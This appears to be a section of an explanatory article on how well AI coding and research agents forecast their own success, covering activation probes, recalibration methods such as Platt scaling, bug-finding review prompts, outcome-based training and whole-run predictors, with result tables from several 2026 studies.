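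Reviewers were overconfident in every pairing of reviewing and repairing model. Even the lowest average estimate, GPT's 51% for Gemini's repairs, was far above Gemini's 22% success rate. Self-preference also can't easily explain high forecasts made before the work starts, because there is no repair to favour yet. Having a different model review the work would therefore not be enough to remove the optimism.

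### What a model represents and what it states

A model might hold useful information about its chances without including it in the number it writes. Researchers look for this information with linear probes. A probe takes the activations h at one point in the model, multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on questions where they know whether the model succeeded, then test the probe on other questions. If they record the activations after the model has read the question but before it starts to answer, the probe's prediction can't be based on a finished answer.

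Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used such probes on mathematics and coding problems. In the mathematics results below, a model succeeded if the most common of its five answers was correct. The last two columns show predictions from the question's text alone.

| Model | Success rate | Probe AUROC | AUROC from word frequencies | AUROC from question length |
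|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 91% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probes beat the text-based predictions, so the activations contain information that word counts don't capture. But the linear probe became less accurate as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. This would make sense if the outcome depended more on reasoning that hadn't happened yet. An agent's long run would also be hard to predict from its first activations for the same reason. A nonlinear probe reached 0.76 at high reasoning, so some of the information may have been present in a form the linear probe couldn't use.

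On coding problems, where success meant that at least one of five programs was correct, the probes scored 0.90 and 0.91 for two small Qwen models. Most of that was predictable from the wording of the problem, since predictions based only on word frequencies scored about 0.85. For GPT-OSS, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

The activations also reflected general difficulty better than they reflected the model's own ability. On contest problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for students, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. A model's activations could therefore indicate that a problem was hard without reliably indicating whether the model would solve it.

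Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the probes with text-based predictions, not with the models' stated confidence, so these results don't establish a gap between what models represent and what they state. A probe also learns the model's average success rate from the results used to fit it, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would not show that the model itself represents how often it succeeds. Probes therefore help more to explain why forecasts rank tasks badly than why the average forecast is too high.

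A training experiment gives better evidence that models can learn to express such information. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state its confidence after answering factual questions. Their reward was mathematically the same as the one that halved accuracy in the search experiment, but here accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating the model's success rate as its confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.23, so the model had learned to give higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be correct, as well as to lower its confidence overall.

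Guo and colleagues then examined the model's activations at the point where it writes its confidence. Before training, the activations indicated a high number whether the answer was right or wrong. After training, they indicated a low number more often when the answer was wrong. The model's internal representations otherwise changed little, and its output changed most at the confidence number. Guo and colleagues conclude that the training improved how the model expressed a signal it already had.

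That conclusion is plausible, but the model could instead have learned a new way to combine existing information about the question, such as how obscure its subject is. One could test this by fitting a probe to the original model and comparing its predictions with the trained model's stated confidence on the same questions. If the probe did equally well, the information would have been available before training.

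Coding agents' activations also contain information about whether their code works. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two open models on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Probes that estimated whether the code at each point in a run would pass its tests reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 for one model and 0.73 for the other. For one of the models, probes trained to predict the state of the code 25 steps later had an AUROC of about 0.55 on Verified and 0.65 on Pro.

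These AUROCs compare points from different tasks and different stages of a run. The code always fails before the agent's first edit, so a probe could do better than chance by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. It could also do so by recognizing easy tasks. Silva and colleagues also point out that finding information in the activations doesn't prove the agent uses it.

Using probes on the same collection of runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could barely tell from the first ten turns which attempts at a task would succeed. The activations contained information about how far the run had progressed and which code repository the agent was working on. Three simple measures of length beat the best probe by 0.03 to 0.09 in AUROC across tasks, but were no better than chance within a task.

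When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues added a feature that revealed the outcome, the probe detected it perfectly, so the method could pick up a strong signal. For one of the two models, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, although the probe could have missed a weaker signal. Early in a coding run, an agent's internal state therefore seems to contain little information about whether that attempt will succeed. It may still contain more information about the task's difficulty than the agent's forecast reflects. Testing this would require comparing a probe with the agent's stated forecast on the same coding tasks before work begins.

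## Correcting the forecasts

A correction can shift an agent's forecasts so that their average matches its success rate, or it can make the forecasts higher for tasks the agent will complete than for tasks it will fail. The first is much easier. Timing also matters, because a method that needs finished work can't help a user decide whether to start a task.

| Method | Effect on the level | Effect on the ranking | Earliest use |
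|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration from past results | Repairs it on similar tasks | None | Before an attempt |
| Prediction from task difficulty | Sets it from past results | Probably improves it | Before an attempt |
| Training on outcomes | Repairs most of it | Improves it at the first step | At the agent's first action |
| Asking a reviewer to find bugs | Repairs part of it | Differs by model | After an attempt |
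| Combining an advance forecast with a review | Small | No clear gain | After an attempt |
| Prediction from the whole run | Repairs it on similar tasks | Improves it | After an attempt |

### Recalibration from past results

For Platt scaling, the S-shaped correction mentioned earlier, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives the formula as

corrected forecast = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

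Here p is the stated forecast, and logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is its log-odds. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns log-odds back into a probability. The user collects past forecasts and outcomes, then chooses the a and b that make those outcomes most probable. Changing b moves all the forecasts up or down, while a controls how far apart they are. Forecasts that are already calibrated give a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves them unchanged.

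The ten forecasts from the scoring example averaged 0.75, although the agent completed only four of the tasks. The best fit to them is a = 1.26 and b = −1.95. A forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.69, 0.8 becomes 0.45, 0.7 becomes 0.29 and 0.6 becomes 0.19. The average is now 0.40, the same as the success rate, and the Brier score falls from 0.333 to 0.213. The AUROC is still 0.73, because the tasks stay in the same order as long as a is positive.

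Ten outcomes are too few to rely on in practice, but 50 can be enough. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples reduced calibration error substantially. For an agent that completes about 35% of its tasks, 50 outcomes determine the success rate only to within 13 points either way, but that is precise enough to remove most of a 35-point gap between forecast and actual success.

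Temperature scaling is a simpler form of Platt scaling that keeps a but drops b, so it cannot move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. This makes it a poor choice for an agent that forecasts 70% and succeeds 35% of the time. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model with 1 billion parameters answered science questions with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262, and Platt scaling to 0.030.

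Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. It calibrated the models in that comparison about as well as Platt scaling did, but it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. A user who wants to delegate only the most promising tenth of tasks may then be unable to pick them out, because a third of all tasks could share the highest forecast.

Any of these curves can make forecasts calibrated without making them useful. Another model in the same study answered 89.2% of the questions correctly, but its confidence had an AUROC of 0.509. After recalibration, it would state about 89% for nearly every question. Recalibration is more useful where the ranking is already good. The web research agents that Li and colleagues tested had a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the final step and were 34 points too confident, so recalibrating them would have given their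 users fairly informative probabilities.

The past outcomes must come from similar tasks. A curve with a = 1 and b = −1.47 would turn a 70% forecast into 35%, which is roughly the correction GPT-5.2-Codex needed on SWE-bench Pro. In the auction experiment, the related model GPT-5.2 forecast 63% on easier repairs and completed 81% of them. The same curve would have lowered its forecast to 28%, increasing the error from less than 20 points to more than 50.

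*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) fits separate calibration curves to clusters of similar tasks. This improves on a single curve by taking the kind of task into account, and it can also change the ranking of forecasts. A 70% forecast on a kind of task that the agent usually fails may end up below a 60% forecast on a kind it usually completes.

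### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues tried to reduce overconfidence by changing the reviewer's prompt. In the standard version, they asked for the probability that a finished repair was correct. In the alternative, they told the reviewer that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, and to report them before giving a probability.

| Reviewer | ECE, standard | ECE, bug-finding | AUROC, standard | AUROC, bug-finding | Fall in forecast on good repairs | Fall in forecast on failed repairs |
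|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 8 points | 16 points |

All three reviewers became less overconfident, and the share of failed repairs that received a forecast of 0.7 or higher fell from 72% to 45%. But the average forecasts were still 20 to 40 points too high. The Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, all worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 they would have received by always forecasting each agent's success rate.

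For GPT, the prompt lowered the forecasts on good and failed repairs by almost the same amount (p = 0.70). Recalibration is a better way to lower all the forecasts. Platt scaling of the standard reviews gave an ECE of 0.01 and needs no second review. The error would probably be larger on new tasks, because success rates on two random sets of 100 tasks typically differ by about 5 points by chance. The error would still be far below 0.30. The bug-finding reviews also cost more, at $0.52 each compared with $0.23 for the standard reviews.

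A uniform shift can also do harm. A prompt that lowers every forecast by 12 points could make a well-calibrated reviewer pessimistic about tasks that an agent usually completes.

Gemini and Claude lowered their forecasts more on failed repairs than on good ones, but neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so this is only weak evidence that looking for bugs improved their judgement. Claude's AUROC was 0.64, the same as for the forecasts it made before starting work.

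A repair to Open Library, an online book catalogue, shows how the bug-finding prompt can help. The repair was meant to make an identifier appear in search results, and it added one line to a list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success because the line matched how the code handled other identifiers. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and found that the function that builds the response still left the field out. It gave the repair a 25% chance, and the repair failed.

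Everything the reviewer needed was in the repository. But in the qutebrowser case, the code did not contain the correct name of the setting, so a more suspicious reading might not have revealed the error. The prompt also doesn't always make a reviewer suspicious enough. In another example, the bug-finding reviewer dismissed what it found as "minor concerns" and estimated an 85% chance of success for a repair that failed, only 7 points lower than the standard reviewer's estimate.

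### Combining forecasts

An advance forecast and a review use different information, so combining them might cancel some of their errors. Kaddour and colleagues combined each model's two estimates by taking the average, the lower or the higher. Taking the lower reduced ECE from the standard review's 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but made almost no difference for Gemini. The bug-finding prompt did better for all three models.

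Kaddour and colleagues conclude that when the two estimates disagree, the more cautious one is usually correct. But when agents fail 65% to 78% of their tasks, the lower estimate will usually be closer to the result even if it contains no extra information. The lower estimate had an AUROC of 0.57 for GPT and 0.54 for Claude, slightly worse than the review alone.

Using the higher number gave the best AUROC of any method for GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but also the worst overconfidence. In principle, a user could keep that ranking and correct the overconfidence by recalibration. But the advance forecasts alone scored 0.62 and 0.64, and with 100 tasks each AUROC could be off by about 0.13, so the advantage may be due to chance.

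Agreement between models did not predict success. Their advance forecasts agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Gemini forecast success on almost every task, so nearly all the shared predictions were of success. The 13% is lower than any single model's success rate, which suggests that a shared prediction counted as right only if all three agents succeeded.

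With bug-finding reviews, the three models agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. That is about 17 correct shared predictions per 100 tasks, up from about 11 with the earlier forecasts. Most repairs had failed, so part of the improvement must come from reviewers predicting failure more often. The type of review was also not the only change, because the models made the earlier forecasts before the work and the bug-finding ones after it.

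A user can also run one model several times and check whether its answers agree. Li and colleagues tested ten measures of agreement across eight attempts at each question. On BrowseComp, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.86 for one model and 0.84 for another, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 for the same models' final stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, agreement did better than stated confidence, at 0.78 and 0.82 compared with 0.76 and 0.74. That gain is small given that eight runs cost about eight times as much as one.

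### Training an agent on its own outcomes

Hathidara trained agents to state better forecasts in the first place. His method uses reinforcement learning:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step, it writes an action and a confidence c that the attempt will succeed.
2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0). That outcome becomes the label for every step of the attempt.
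3. Each step earns a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², with small additions described below.
4. The training compares each attempt's outcome and each step's reward with the averages for the six attempts. It then makes the actions and numbers that scored above average more likely.

The score used in the last step is

A = (Y − average Y) + (r − average r)

where r is the step's reward. Training ran for 120 rounds with four tasks in each. The labels cost nothing extra, because this kind of training already makes several attempts at every task.

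The reward in step 3 is 1 minus the squared error that the Brier score averages, so it is also a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent with a true chance of success p maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected reward of 0.79, while stating 90% gives 0.43.

The full reward includes a small, harmless bonus for stating a number in the right format. In two of the four versions, it also includes a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which keeps the stated confidence c away from 0 and 1 and makes the reward not quite proper. With this second bonus, an agent whose chance of success is p does best by stating (p + 0.2) / 1.4, so an agent with a 5% chance should state 18%. In the version that added this bonus to the basic reward, confidence averaged 16% when about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The bonus could therefore explain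 most of the remaining optimism.

Hathidara tested the method mainly on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Over all steps, ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115 across the four versions of the method, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. A control that rewarded only the format left both almost unchanged. The forecasts improved without reducing the agent's success rate, which stayed at about 20%. One of the rewards that Xuan and colleagues tried on search agents improved forecasts but made the agents worse at their task.

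Most of the improvement came from learning how rarely attempts succeed. Only 4.6% to 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated that rate at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054, the same range as the trained agents' scores. In the first three steps, where success is more common, the trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.137 and 0.157, slightly better than the 0.151 to 0.162 that a constant forecast would get.

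The ranking also improved, mainly at the first step, where pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The untrained agent began to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones only after seeing the results of its first actions, whereas the trained agent did so immediately. Hathidara suggests that the early improvement comes from tasks on which all six attempts ended the same way, because they push the agent's confidence towards that outcome at every step, including the first.

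Training therefore improves the choice of tasks mainly by letting users choose earlier. When Hathidara selected the half of the tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, 35% to 36% of attempts succeeded, whether or not the agent had been trained.

Training did not teach the agent to predict which attempts at an ALFWorld task would fail. Within-task AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 after it, and no trained version improved significantly on the tasks available for comparison. In TextWorld, the set of text adventures, within-task AUROC rose significantly over the first three steps, but only to 0.506, and it did not rise significantly over the whole run. An agent that had learned only to write its confidence in the right format scored 0.517, so the confidence reward may not have caused the rise.

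Hathidara tested small models on text games and trained each version only once. A 14-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.729, which is within the margin of error. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so most users of commercial agents can't use it.

In a separate experiment on recorded shopping runs, the formula used for the confidence reward had little effect on how well the forecasts ranked tasks. Six formulas produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them was the distance between forecast and outcome, which is not a proper scoring rule. An improper rule distorts an agent's forecasts, but they can still rank tasks usefully.

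### Predicting success from the whole run

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, ignore the agent's stated confidence. Their method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. It summarizes a finished run in 48 numbers:

- 19 describe how these probabilities change during the run.
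- 14 describe the first and last steps.
- 10 describe how steady the probabilities are within a step.
- 5 describe the number and length of the steps.

A logistic model turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of success, as the linear probes described earlier do. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to runs with known outcomes and tested them on other runs from the same question set. The agents could search the web and run Python code. The table compares the agents' stated confidence with the probabilities from the version of the method that keeps only the most useful features.

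| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, whole run | AUROC, stated | AUROC, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The ECE comparison is biased towards the new method, because only that method was trained on past outcomes. Platt scaling of the stated confidence would have been a fairer baseline. Zhang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to simpler scores based on token probabilities, but the error on Humanity's Last Exam stayed above 0.43. This is expected, because temperature scaling can't move a forecast from above 50% to below it. AUROC is a better measure of what the extra features add, since recalibration can't change it. It rose by about 0.10, 0.11 and 0.03.

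The method can still separate likely successes from likely failures on new tasks even when its probabilities are no longer accurate. Zhang and colleagues fitted one model to MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked answers about as well as a model fitted to the exam itself (AUROC of 0.645 versus 0.644), but its probabilities were much less accurate (ECE of 0.504 versus 0.031). A user could keep such a model and refit only the curve that converts its scores into probabilities, which takes far fewer outcomes than fitting all the weights.

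Zhang and colleagues also fitted a general model to seven question sets and tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require planning and several tools. Its ECE was 0.118, slightly better than the 0.142 of a model fitted to GAIA, but its AUROC was lower (0.647 compared with 0.686) and its Brier score was worse. The model fitted to GAIA had few tasks to learn from, so the general model's small advantage in calibration is weak evidence of how the two would compare if more outcomes were available.

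Mammen and colleagues tested the method on three small coding models doing command-line, database and Python tasks. Its AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 across the nine combinations of model and task type. A probe of the models' activations at the points where they chose actions scored from 0.650 to 0.842 and did better in eight of the nine. Either approach would help a user decide which finished work to check. But both studies compare runs on different tasks, so the scores may reflect how hard the tasks were more than how well each run went.

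Whole-run predictors also need data that many commercial models don't provide, such as token probabilities or activations. They may add little when an agent already judges its finished work well. In web research, for example, combining token probabilities with stated confidence didn't help.

### Predicting difficulty before an attempt

Before an attempt, a user can predict success from the records of other agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) borrows a method from educational testing, in which each agent has an ability and each task a difficulty. In its simplest form, the prediction is

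P(success) = σ(ability − difficulty)

The ability estimate comes from how the language model and its harness performed on past tasks. The difficulty estimate comes from features of the new task, so it can be made before anyone attempts the task. If an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the forecast is 50%, and each additional point of ability multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. For a given agent, the difficulty estimate therefore determines how the forecasts rank tasks, and the ability estimate corrects the forecasts' overall level.

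Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor of this kind that reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks. The version described earlier, which used only the problem statement, reached 0.786. Both figures are inflated because they were computed over strong and weak agents together. The extra features may also be unavailable for a new task if they come from its official solution or hidden tests.
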